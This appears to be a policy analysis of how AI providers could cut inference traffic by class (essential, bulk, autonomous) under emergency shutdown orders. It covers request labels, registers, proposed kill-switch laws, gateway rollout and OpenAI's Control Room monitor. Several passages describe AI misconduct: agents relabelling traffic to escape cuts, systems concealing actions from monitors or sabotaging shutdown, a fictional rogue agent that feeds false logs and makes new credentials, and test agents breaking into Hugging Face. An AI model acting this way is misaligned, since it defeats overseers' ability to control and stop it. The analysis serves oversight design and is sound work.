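Even a provider with perfect information couldn't put every request into just one of the three classes. A hospital might use an agent to read incoming patients' notes, order routine tests and alert a nurse to the urgent cases. The agent's traffic would be both autonomous and essential. A program that screens the day's medical scans overnight is a batch job, but patients could come to harm if the results weren't ready in the morning.

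Chat and autonomous work overlap as well. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offers an agent called Copilot that can work on a task alone. According to the *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), a developer can create a task for it through a chat conversation. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a larger collection of Copilot agent sessions, about 87% of sessions began with a comment, review, typed prompt or assigned issue. About 2% began with a failed automatic check, an alert or a rare trigger such as a schedule.

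Who starts a task is a poor guide to how autonomous it is. Zheng and colleagues found that people started 64% of tasks on their platform and automatic triggers started 36%. The tasks people started were often larger. A tenth of them needed at least 12 requests, and the longest 1% lasted over 24 minutes. For automatically triggered tasks, those thresholds were 5 requests and 5 minutes. In the coding traffic that Wang and colleagues analysed, people set the tasks but agents sent most of the requests. A rule that exempted every task started by a person from load shedding would therefore exempt most of the long agent runs.

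### Three labels for each request

Separate labels for harm, delay and autonomy would avoid this problem. The harm label would record how much damage an interruption would do, as Google's criticality levels do. The delay label would give the latest time an answer is still useful. The autonomy label would record whether a person reads each answer, approves each action, or does neither. The table applies these labels to the cases above and to two simpler ones.

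| Use | Harm if interrupted | Tolerance of delay | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital triage agent | High | Seconds | High |
| Overnight screening of scans | High | Until early morning | Low, if a doctor reads every result |
| Coding agent started from a chat window | Low | Hours | High |
| Emergency dispatcher translating a call | High | Seconds | Low |
| Shopper asking about shoes | Low | A minute | Low |

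With a single label, someone would have to decide whether the triage agent counts as essential or autonomous. A restriction on agents would stop it if it were labeled autonomous but wouldn't apply to it if it were labeled essential. With three labels, an operator could stop agents whose interruption would do little harm and keep the triage agent running, provided a nurse approves each test it orders.

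The delay label should be a time, not a category. Suppose screening the scans takes three hours and doctors start work at 7 a.m. The job can wait until 4 a.m. but is urgent after that, so a "can wait hours" label that was correct at midnight would be wrong by 5 a.m. llm-d already has an optional rule that serves the earliest deadline first, but only within one tenant's queue.

The coding agent's autonomy label has to change during the session, when the developer stops typing and the agent takes over. A provider can observe this change in its own products, but would depend on other companies to report it for their agents. In Anthropic's Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the program act without any approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions do so more than 40% of the time. The same product can therefore need different labels for different users.

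The harm label is the hardest to get right, because harm depends on what people can do without the model. Stopping the triage agent does little damage if nurses can take over within a minute, but if the hospital has since cut those nurses' shifts, the agent deserves a higher label even though its work hasn't changed. A hospital could test the label by switching the agent off during a drill, much as Netflix tests its labels by making requests fail on purpose.

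An operator could map the 27 combinations of three labels with three levels each onto four or five priority bands, and Google decided that four levels of criticality were enough. The main advantage of separate labels is that a different person can supply each one. A customer knows its deadline and an agent's developer knows who approves the agent's actions, but neither is a neutral judge of harm. Callers can misreport any of the three labels, but they have the strongest reason to exaggerate harm, which is how label inflation starts.

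### Agent identifiers

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. This would make it easier to tell which requests belong to the same agent, and anyone dealing with an instance could look up information about it. Chan considers identifiers most justified where a system can have a large effect on the world, for example by moving money or contacting people.

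*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) applies the idea to agents. An agent's identifier could come with certificates or a description of the system. If the agent splits a task among subagents, the identifier could link their activities to the original agent. The identifier would also let someone act against one harmful agent, as an operating system can stop a single program by its process number. Without an identifier, a provider may have to cut off a customer's whole account to stop one of the customer's agents.

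An identifier is useful only if someone vouches for it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) adapts the login standards that websites already use. An agent would have a local identifier within its own organisation and a global one for the rest of the internet. If a hospital's agent contacted an outside service, the service could trace the global identifier to the hospital, whose login server would confirm that the agent exists.

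This would do more to solve the session problem than the classification problem. The hospital's login server can confirm that an agent belongs to the hospital, but the agent might be triaging patients or ordering printer paper, so someone still has to attach a harm label. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that criminals could steal identifiers or use them to single out agents and their users. An identifier that came with emergency priority would be more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one.

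### How AI traffic divides

Keys that OpenRouter classes as agentic processed 76% of its 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). OpenRouter's data is a weaker proxy for global trends than the business site SaaStr suggests. SaaStr considers it fair because half the volume comes from outside the United States, but OpenRouter's chief operating officer puts the company's share of the world's AI inference at about 1%. Its customers are also developers, so people who chat in a provider's own app don't appear in the figures.

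Shares of traffic measured in tokens also differ greatly from shares measured in tasks. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that coding tasks done by agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as chats about code. If one task in a hundred were done by a coding agent and the rest were chats about code, agents would use 91% of the tokens. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, where every task involves an agent, the median request had 70,000 tokens of input and 188 of output.

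Most of those input tokens are repeats that the server can take from its cache. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that cached text makes up more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter. Wang and colleagues cite a rate of 54 to 62% for chat. If these rates held for all of OpenRouter's October traffic, agents would account for about 53% of the tokens that servers had to process from scratch, not 76%. This rough estimate suggests that stopping all agents would free much less capacity than the token counts imply.

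Provider-wide figures are scarce. PitchBook (2026), an investor report, gives Google's total for May 2026 as 3.2 quadrillion tokens, and says its parent company Alphabet handles more than 15 billion tokens a minute for customers who connect directly through its API. That comes to about 670 trillion a month, roughly a fifth of the total. The rest presumably includes Google's own products, where Google knows the application. The two figures may cover different periods, and the API traffic includes both agents and chat apps that people use.

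Anthropic's study of tool calls gives some idea of how closely people supervise agents. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and 73% of all calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The classifier overestimated people's involvement, so at least a quarter of the calls probably had none. For complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, about a third had none.

The mix of traffic also changes with the hour. Zheng and colleagues found that requests on weekday nights fell to 18% of their daytime level, while automatically triggered tasks were spread more evenly over the day, so automatic work makes up a larger share of traffic at 3 a.m. than at noon. None of these sources separates batch jobs from other traffic or estimates how much use is essential, so the 5% in the following example is an assumption.

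### When 5% of demand is essential

Suppose an operator wants to let only essential requests through. It uses a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, meaning that it stops a tenth of essential requests and passes a tenth of the others. Out of every 1,000 requests:

- 50 are essential, of which 45 pass and 5 stop;
- 950 are not essential, of which 95 pass and 855 stop.

In total 140 requests pass, or 14% of demand, and about two thirds of them (95) are not essential. The classifier is right nine times in ten, but non-essential requests are so much more common that the ones it wrongly passes outnumber all the essential requests.

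How bad this is depends on why the operator is cutting traffic. If the operator is short of capacity, cutting demand by 86% is plenty, but if the aim is to stop something dangerous, a tenth of it continues. In both cases, a tenth of essential use stops.

The operator can make the classifier more lenient or stricter, but only by exchanging one kind of mistake for the other. Suppose the classifier gives each request a score, and the scores of essential and non-essential requests follow two bell curves of equal width. Moving the threshold then has these effects:

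| Setting | Essential requests stopped | Other requests passed | Share of demand that passes | Non-essential share of what passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 1% | 41% | 44% | 89% |
| Equal errors | 10% | 10% | 14% | 68% |
| Strict | 41% | 1% | 4% | 24% |

For long tasks, classifying whole accounts is better than classifying each request, provided that a misclassified customer can reach someone who can restore its service. If the system classifies requests independently, most essential agent tasks with 20 calls will lose at least one call, as in the previous section's example. If it classifies accounts, nine hospitals in ten keep full service and the tenth has none until someone corrects the mistake.

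### Registering essential users in advance

Alternatively, the provider could decide who is essential before the emergency. Hospitals, power companies and emergency services would apply for essential status, someone would check their claims, and the provider would mark their credentials. Suppose registered accounts carry 90% of essential demand, and 1% of non-essential demand also passes because it uses those accounts. Of 1,000 requests, 50 of them essential, 45 essential requests and about 10 others would pass. This blocks as many essential requests as the classifier does, but it lets through about 5% of all demand instead of 14%, and only a sixth of the requests that pass are non-essential.

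These rates are also assumptions, and registration might work less well in practice. PPC Land cites research by the security company LayerX in which 47% of AI conversations at businesses took place outside the employer's control. If essential use followed the same pattern, registering organisations' accounts would protect only 53% of it, far less than the classifier does. The protected share is probably higher, because a hospital is more likely to use its official account for a triage system than for a memo, but a doctor who relies on a personal subscription would still lose access.

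The better argument for registration is that people can find its mistakes early. A hospital can check its status and test its credentials before an emergency, and report any errors. With a classifier, the hospital learns of a mistake only when a request fails during the emergency.

Registration takes a lot of work. If 50,000 organisations applied and each application took two hours to check, the checks would occupy about 55 people for a year. Registrations would need regular renewal because hospitals change software, vendors change keys and clinics close. Each organisation would also have to give its essential programs separate credentials. Otherwise, a hospital's press team would have the same status as its emergency department. Organisations that use several AI providers would have to register with each one unless the providers shared a register.

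A register also creates risks. A list of the AI systems that hospitals and power companies can't do without would be useful to an attacker. Small organisations may not have the staff to apply, and large companies have lawyers who can argue that almost anything they do is essential. Some essential uses also start only after the emergency begins, such as a charity using a model to match flood victims with shelters.

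In the example, running the classifier on everyone who hasn't registered would admit about 21 non-essential requests for each essential one. Of each 1,000 requests, 5 essential ones and about 940 others come from unregistered users, and the classifier would pass four or five of the essential ones and 94 of the others. Staff who can grant temporary status by telephone would be slower, but they could ask the charity what it is doing and call back to check.

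## Cutting AI traffic by class under an emergency order

A register of hospitals and power companies protects them only if the people who order and carry out a cut have to respect it. No US law yet gives the government a specific power to order cuts to AI services, but several proposals would create one, and officials have already used an export law to achieve a similar result. European Union law includes a power to restrict AI models.

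### Who could order a cut

The most detailed American text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. Congress hasn't passed it. The bill would cover a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates such a system.
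- It offers the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Few companies will reach that revenue, according to Monique Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident has occurred:

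- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

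Incidents during structured testing don't count. The bill sets no minimum level of harm for loss of control, and one of its examples is a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission. Under a literal reading, a coding agent that switched off a safety check could count.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, shut the system down, or suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern" that poses a risk. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, matched to how severe and immediate the danger is. These start with throttling and include disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

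The bill doesn't define throttling, but it lists the rate of inference, users' access and the allocation of computing power as things a company might throttle or otherwise alter. Slowing service to every customer by 60%, including hospitals, would fit that description, and so would stopping only bulk jobs.

Disobeying an order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. That $20 million is about two weeks' revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, but only about three and a half hours' revenue for one that earns $50 billion a year.

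No kind of use is exempt, only organisations that offer a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do. The paragraph on emergency orders doesn't repeat this duty, and requires only that the action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. A hospital would therefore keep its service only if the Secretary, or the company carrying out the order, chose to spare it.

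The clause on use patterns comes closest to allowing a cut by class. For example, the Secretary could name agents that run code on other people's machines. The clause fits bulk traffic poorly, because the pattern has to pose a risk of an incident, a crime or a breach of the service's terms, and bulk jobs such as summarising invoices overnight rarely do.

California's plans are less detailed. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November 2026 that would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system itself, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). *Gavin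 Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that the full proposal describes several layers of intervention instead of one on-off switch, which leaves room for a partial cut. The plan still needs legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly when he takes office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

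A day after California's announcement, three members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the act would include "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors are still taking advice on the bill's wording.

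The European Commission already has a related power under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which lets it ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce this from 2 August 2026. The article covers a model's availability on the market and doesn't mention classes of use.

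### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off one class of users, foreign nationals, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the country and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied but called the rationale wrong (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). The order forced a shutdown of the models, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*.

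An order aimed at foreigners thus also cut off Americans, probably because an AI account doesn't usually record its user's nationality, and a company's API key may serve staff from twenty countries. Without a label that matched the order, Anthropic could comply safely only by cutting off everyone.

The government gave no specific details of its security concern, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). It lifted the export restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) calls this use of an export law awkward and cites the episode as a reason for the bill.

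### Priority when there is room for everyone

An order to stop a class of traffic requires a different control from the priority rules that servers use under overload. Suppose a provider can serve 120 units of work and receives 100, of which 5 are essential, 35 interactive (people reading each answer as it comes), 25 bulk and 35 autonomous. If the order covers autonomous work, giving that work the lowest priority would stop none of it, because the provider can serve all 100 units.

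The provider could instead set a class's quota to zero, which refuses every request in that class even if half the servers are idle. Or it could cap its total output below demand, for example at 40 units. The cap creates an artificial shortage, and the provider then allocates the 40 units by its usual priority rules.

A cap on total traffic is a poor way to stop a particular class because demand changes over the day. At noon, essential and interactive work fill all 40 units. If interactive demand falls to 7 units at night, the two classes need only 12, and the other 28 go to 25 units of bulk work and 3 of autonomous work. The cap suits a shortage of electricity or processors, where the total matters. If the danger comes from the agents, the provider needs a zero quota for autonomous work.

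llm-d's dispatch ceilings could also hold back a class, but a ceiling of zero stops every lower band as well, so the class to be stopped has to rank last. The held requests would then expire in the queue with an error code that prompts some clients to retry almost at once. Refusing them at the gateway avoids both problems.

### From the order to the first refusal

The provider needs someone who can be reached at any hour, has the authority to act on an order, and can check that the order is real. A forged order would be an easy way to disrupt thousands of businesses. The government could sign its orders digitally, and the provider could confirm them by calling a number agreed in advance. Each order should state which models and classes it covers, any exemptions, and when it expires. Under the House bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to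 obey the order in the meantime.

Staff then translate the order's words into labels. "Autonomous agents, except in hospitals" might become every request with a high autonomy label unless it comes from a registered hospital account. Staff need a rule for requests without an autonomy label. If the provider accepts these requests, developers can keep their agents running by leaving the label off. Refusing them may stop chat programs whose developers never added a label. WeChat gives unlisted actions the lowest priority, and a similar rule for unlabeled requests makes sense when the aim is to stop something dangerous. Publishing the rule in advance would give developers a reason to label their traffic.

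The new settings have to reach every gateway. If a provider has 200 gateways and each has a 99% chance of applying an update correctly, all 200 will do so only about 13% of the time, and on average two will keep the old settings. Each gateway should report which version it is running, and the provider should take out of service any gateway that doesn't report the new version. Staff can also send labelled test requests from outside and see which ones get through. If customers reach the model through a cloud company's gateways, that company has to make the change too.

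The gateways can now refuse new requests with a permission error, which AWS's libraries don't retry. The message should say that a government order is in force and when the provider expects to review access, so that an agent's developer doesn't waste time looking for a bug.

### Work already in progress

Refusing new requests doesn't interrupt answers that servers are already generating, and a long answer can take nearly a minute. llm-d can end running requests, but only when more important requests are waiting, so this won't help if the service has spare capacity. The provider needs a separate command that cancels every running request in the class.

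Agents in the middle of a task are harder to deal with. The provider can drain them by refusing new tasks but letting current ones finish. On the agent platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, 1% of the tasks that people started ran for more than 24 minutes, so draining would take at least that long. That may be acceptable if the aim is to save electricity, but not if it is to stop an agent that is breaking into computers.

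Between these two, the provider could allow each agent two more calls and remove every tool it controls except the one that saves the agent's work.

### Checking compliance

The House bill would require a company to confirm that it had carried out an order, preserve the model and its activity records, and tell users how the order affects them, as far as practicable. The government would then verify compliance through audits, activity data or on-site inspection.

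A count of requests by label doesn't reveal mislabelled traffic. If every agent changed its label to "interactive", the autonomous count would fall to zero while all the work continued. The provider should therefore also compare each class with its normal level for that hour. A 50% jump in interactive traffic a few minutes after a cut to autonomous traffic is strong evidence of relabelling. Staff can then examine a sample of the new requests. They can also examine a sample of refusals to find people the provider cut off by mistake.

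### Restoring service in stages

Lifting the order all at once could cause an overload, and retries could turn it into a metastable failure. Suppose the provider has capacity for 110 units and normally receives 100, of which 25 are bulk work. It stops the bulk work for six hours, and customers keep the jobs for later, which creates a backlog of 150 unit-hours. With 10 units to spare, clearing the backlog takes 15 hours. If customers send all the delayed jobs in the first hour, bulk demand in that hour rises from 25 units to 175.

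The provider could admit 1% of the stopped traffic, then 10%, then 50%, then all of it, raising the share only when waiting times and error rates stay normal. Google gives similar advice for restarting a collapsed service. The provider could also give customers staggered return times.

After a dangerous incident, the provider also has to check at each stage whether the danger has returned. It would probably restore bulk work first, then agents whose actions a person approves, and finally agents that act alone. Even one per cent of a million agents is 10,000, so the first group should be agents whose operators the provider can reach by telephone.

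### OpenAI's 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for tracking and stopping model workloads in the company's research, such as training and evaluation runs. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a job is stopped. One model monitors the reasoning and actions of another and can raise an alarm or pause a job directly. The monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests inference, the server checks whether it still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The 35 seconds come from a cache of recent permissions, and OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it governs. llm-d's standard setup instead lets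 requests through when its picker fails.

Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the time a government needs to reach a decision, but an agent that makes a call every 8 seconds could still make about four more.

The figure doesn't show how fast OpenAI could stop one class of customer traffic. It measures the time after someone has decided which job to stop, and each job has an identifier. Under an order against autonomous use, staff would first have to decide which of millions of customer requests count as autonomous. OpenAI also owns its research jobs, so it can stop a whole job without checking whether a patient depends on it. Cutting customer traffic would require OpenAI to spare some users, reach gateways at other companies and deal with half-finished tasks.

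OpenAI serves customers from a more centralised system, which can already take a deployed model offline, according to 凤凰网. The report does not state how long this takes, and taking a model offline cuts off hospitals along with all its other users.

Checking the order, matching classes to labels and correcting mistakes would probably take much longer than sending out new settings. Meta's switches for product features take effect on its servers within seconds. Control Room's 35 seconds don't include any of the checking, matching or correcting.

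### A cap of 40 units with false labels

The provider in the earlier example has 100 units of demand. If an order caps it at 40 units and every label is accurate, the 5 essential and 35 interactive units fit exactly, and all bulk and autonomous work stops.

Suppose half the autonomous work, 17.5 units, is labeled interactive. The interactive band then has 52.5 units of demand but still only 35 units of capacity, so the provider serves two thirds of it. If the provider chooses requests at random, people get 23.3 of the 35 units they need, and about 12 units of autonomous work continue. More generally, if a share m of the autonomous work is labeled interactive, the provider serves 35/(35 + 35m), or 1/(1 + m), of the band.

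| Autonomous work labelled interactive | Share of the band served | Interactive work served, of 35 | Autonomous work that continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 35 | 0 |
| 10% | 91% | 31.8 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 67% | 23.3 | 11.7 |
| 100% | 50% | 17.5 | 17.5 |

Retries give the mislabelled agents an advantage over people. Suppose people give up after one refusal, while the agents try up to three times in quick succession. In the 50% case, each attempt then succeeds about 55% of the time, so people get 19 units and the agents get 16 of the 17.5 they asked for. Giving retries the same priority as the first attempt, as WeChat does, would remove most of this advantage.

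A cheat gains even more by labeling traffic essential. If the same 17.5 units carried that label, all of them would continue, and people would get half of what they need.

With a zero quota for bulk and autonomous work and no cap, the provider can serve everything labelled interactive, which includes 35 units of real interactive work and 17.5 mislabelled units. The cap stops a third of the mislabelled work but also turns away a third of the people. A provider trying to stop dangerous agents would do better to keep the zero quota without the cap and look for mislabelled requests, since most of the work the cap refuses is honestly labelled.

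### Where a selective cut fits among other responses

Cutting traffic at the gateway is one of several ways to stop an AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University, arranges the responses to an out-of-control system as a ladder.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the company deploying the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
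| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud company | It holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges, data-centre landlords | Many companies have to act, one missed path is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
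| 6 | Cut grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses machines abroad |

Cutting traffic by class belongs on rungs 2 and 3, where the provider can still tell who sent each request. A data centre's operator may be able to switch off one customer's machines but can't tell which prompts on them come from a hospital. Colgan and colleagues rank cutting electricity last because it is the costliest and least precise response. They conclude that American officials couldn't lawfully cut a system's power quickly, and cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If cutting traffic by class fails, the government therefore has no quick and reliable alternative further down the ladder.

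### Customers who move to another provider

Customers refused by one provider may switch to another, and programs that use a routing service can do so automatically. Suppose three providers each have capacity for 110 units of traffic and receive 100, of which 60 are bulk and autonomous work. An order makes one provider stop that work, and all 60 units move to the other two in equal shares. Each then receives 130 units and has to refuse 20. The order has reduced bulk and autonomous work across the three by only 40 units, and has overloaded two providers it didn't address.

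A customer who moves to a different model avoids the danger if the order concerns a fault in the first model. But if the order concerns a kind of use, such as agents that attack computer networks, the attacks continue on the new model, and the government would have to order every large provider to stop that class of traffic at the same time. The House bill directs an order at the company "at issue" after an incident, so it might not cover a provider whose systems had caused no incident.

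### Models that the provider's gateway doesn't serve

A gateway can't refuse requests that never reach it. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines. Some developers also license closed models for private use. Colgan and colleagues describe a fictional mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model into an agent for cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs. The developer can't stop it, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the machines.

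The House bill might not cover this firm either, since a mid-sized company is unlikely to earn $500 million from AI. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so it can be done at smaller sites, which are more numerous and harder to find.

Developers could close part of this gap by licensing a model only to firms that keep a gateway able to carry out emergency orders. Bhargava says some companies already ask their AI vendors for similar controls. A license condition like this wouldn't work for open-weight models, because their users need no continuing relationship with the developer. A selective cut can still be worthwhile if the most dangerous model is available only from its developer, but it would have little effect on agents that run equally well on a downloaded model.

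### The provider's own use

An order that covers only customer traffic may miss the system that caused the emergency. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cutting customers' bulk and autonomous traffic wouldn't have stopped the agents, because OpenAI was running them itself.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different safeguards. An order could name all three. Control Room suggests that research is technically the easiest to cut, since the company knows every job and can stop any of them.

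The House bill is less clear. It refers to technology that a company makes available to others, which might leave out a model that only its own staff use. It also excludes incidents in structured testing, though a test is arguably no longer structured once the system has broken into another company. Lieu and Moran say the bill addresses the Hugging Face incident, so they could settle both points in the text.

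### A dangerous system with essential status

Exempting hospitals from the cuts also exempts any faulty agent that a hospital runs. Suppose the triage agent from the previous section uses the model that caused the emergency. The agent produces a tiny part of the total traffic, but it can order tests and read patient records. Essential accounts are also an obvious target for a rogue agent looking for credentials. The rogue agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario creates new credentials under its owner's verified billing account.

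The exemption should therefore cover the hospital's task and let the provider change the model. The House bill's list of graduated measures includes moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The hospital would need to know about the switch and would get weaker answers, but it wouldn't lose triage altogether. If no safe version is available, the provider could remove the agent's tools so that it can only answer questions, and a nurse could order the tests. Both options need preparation, because a hospital that has never tried the older model can't know which mistakes to expect.

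### Drills

Laws and proposals can require a shutdown procedure that nobody has tested. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises the question of whether anyone has tested the procedures behind recent proposals. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticise current policy for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it. The House bill partly addresses these concerns by requiring specific capabilities, but it leaves the details to later rules and doesn't require a drill.

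Other companies have shown that drills are possible. Meta tests its feature switches on all users once a quarter, and Netflix makes requests fail on purpose to check their labels. An AI provider could start by refusing 1% of bulk requests for ten minutes, with notice to customers, and measure how long the setting takes to reach every gateway. Later drills could stop all bulk work for an hour and then restore it in stages. Registered hospitals could send test requests during a drill to confirm that their status works.

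Stopping real agents in a drill is riskier, since some would leave work half done. Customers could volunteer to take part in exchange for a discount. Well-prepared customers would be more likely to volunteer, so the provider should expect more trouble in a real emergency than in the drill.

### When the provider refuses the wrong people

Any cut by class will stop some essential work because some requests will be misclassified. At 10,000 requests a second, the classifier in the previous section's example would wrongly refuse 180,000 essential requests in an hour. Staff can't review that many one at a time, but if the refusals come from 300 accounts, a few dozen people could call every account holder within the hour.

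A total shutdown would have refused every essential request, so even this inaccurate cut does a tenth as much damage to essential users. The cut compares less favourably if officials would otherwise have done nothing. They may also order a selective cut more readily than a shutdown because it seems harmless, which would make wrongful refusals more frequent.

### Objections to shutdown powers

Critics have good reasons to worry about the emergency power itself. Bureau of AI warns that proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe but don't specify what evidence would be enough. The June 2026 order supports this concern, since the government gave Anthropic no specific details and withdrew the restrictions 18 days later. Anthropic had an interest in calling the order mistaken, and without published evidence outsiders can't judge who was right.

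A higher threshold would prevent some mistaken orders. A draft bill from Anthropic would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. That is five times the number of deaths and ten times the damage in the House bill. But officials can rarely quantify the damage while an incident is developing, so a high threshold could also delay a needed order.

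A mistaken order could last a long time under the House bill. The company's first appeal goes to the Secretary who issued the order. If the Secretary doesn't respond within five days, the appeal fails. The company may also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. If orders lapsed after, say, 72 hours unless a judge renewed them, mistakes would do less harm, and the first response to an emergency would be no slower.

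Orders from individual US states raise a further problem because an AI provider may serve the whole world from the same gateways. An order from California could stop a hospital's service in Ohio, and two states could issue conflicting orders. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would instead let states add stronger protections. Newsom argues that California has to act because the federal government hasn't. A state could limit its orders to requests from its own residents and businesses, but a rogue agent's attack in California can come from a customer anywhere.

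Selective powers also let officials choose who loses service. The House bill would make companies able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the service's terms. An official could misuse this power against a journalist or political opponent, whose suspension would attract less attention than a full shutdown affecting millions of people. The bill does allow orders only after an incident, and it requires the action to be proportionate to the incident and reported to Congress afterwards. Publishing the classes each order covers and requiring a judge's approval for orders that name individuals would make misuse easier to detect.
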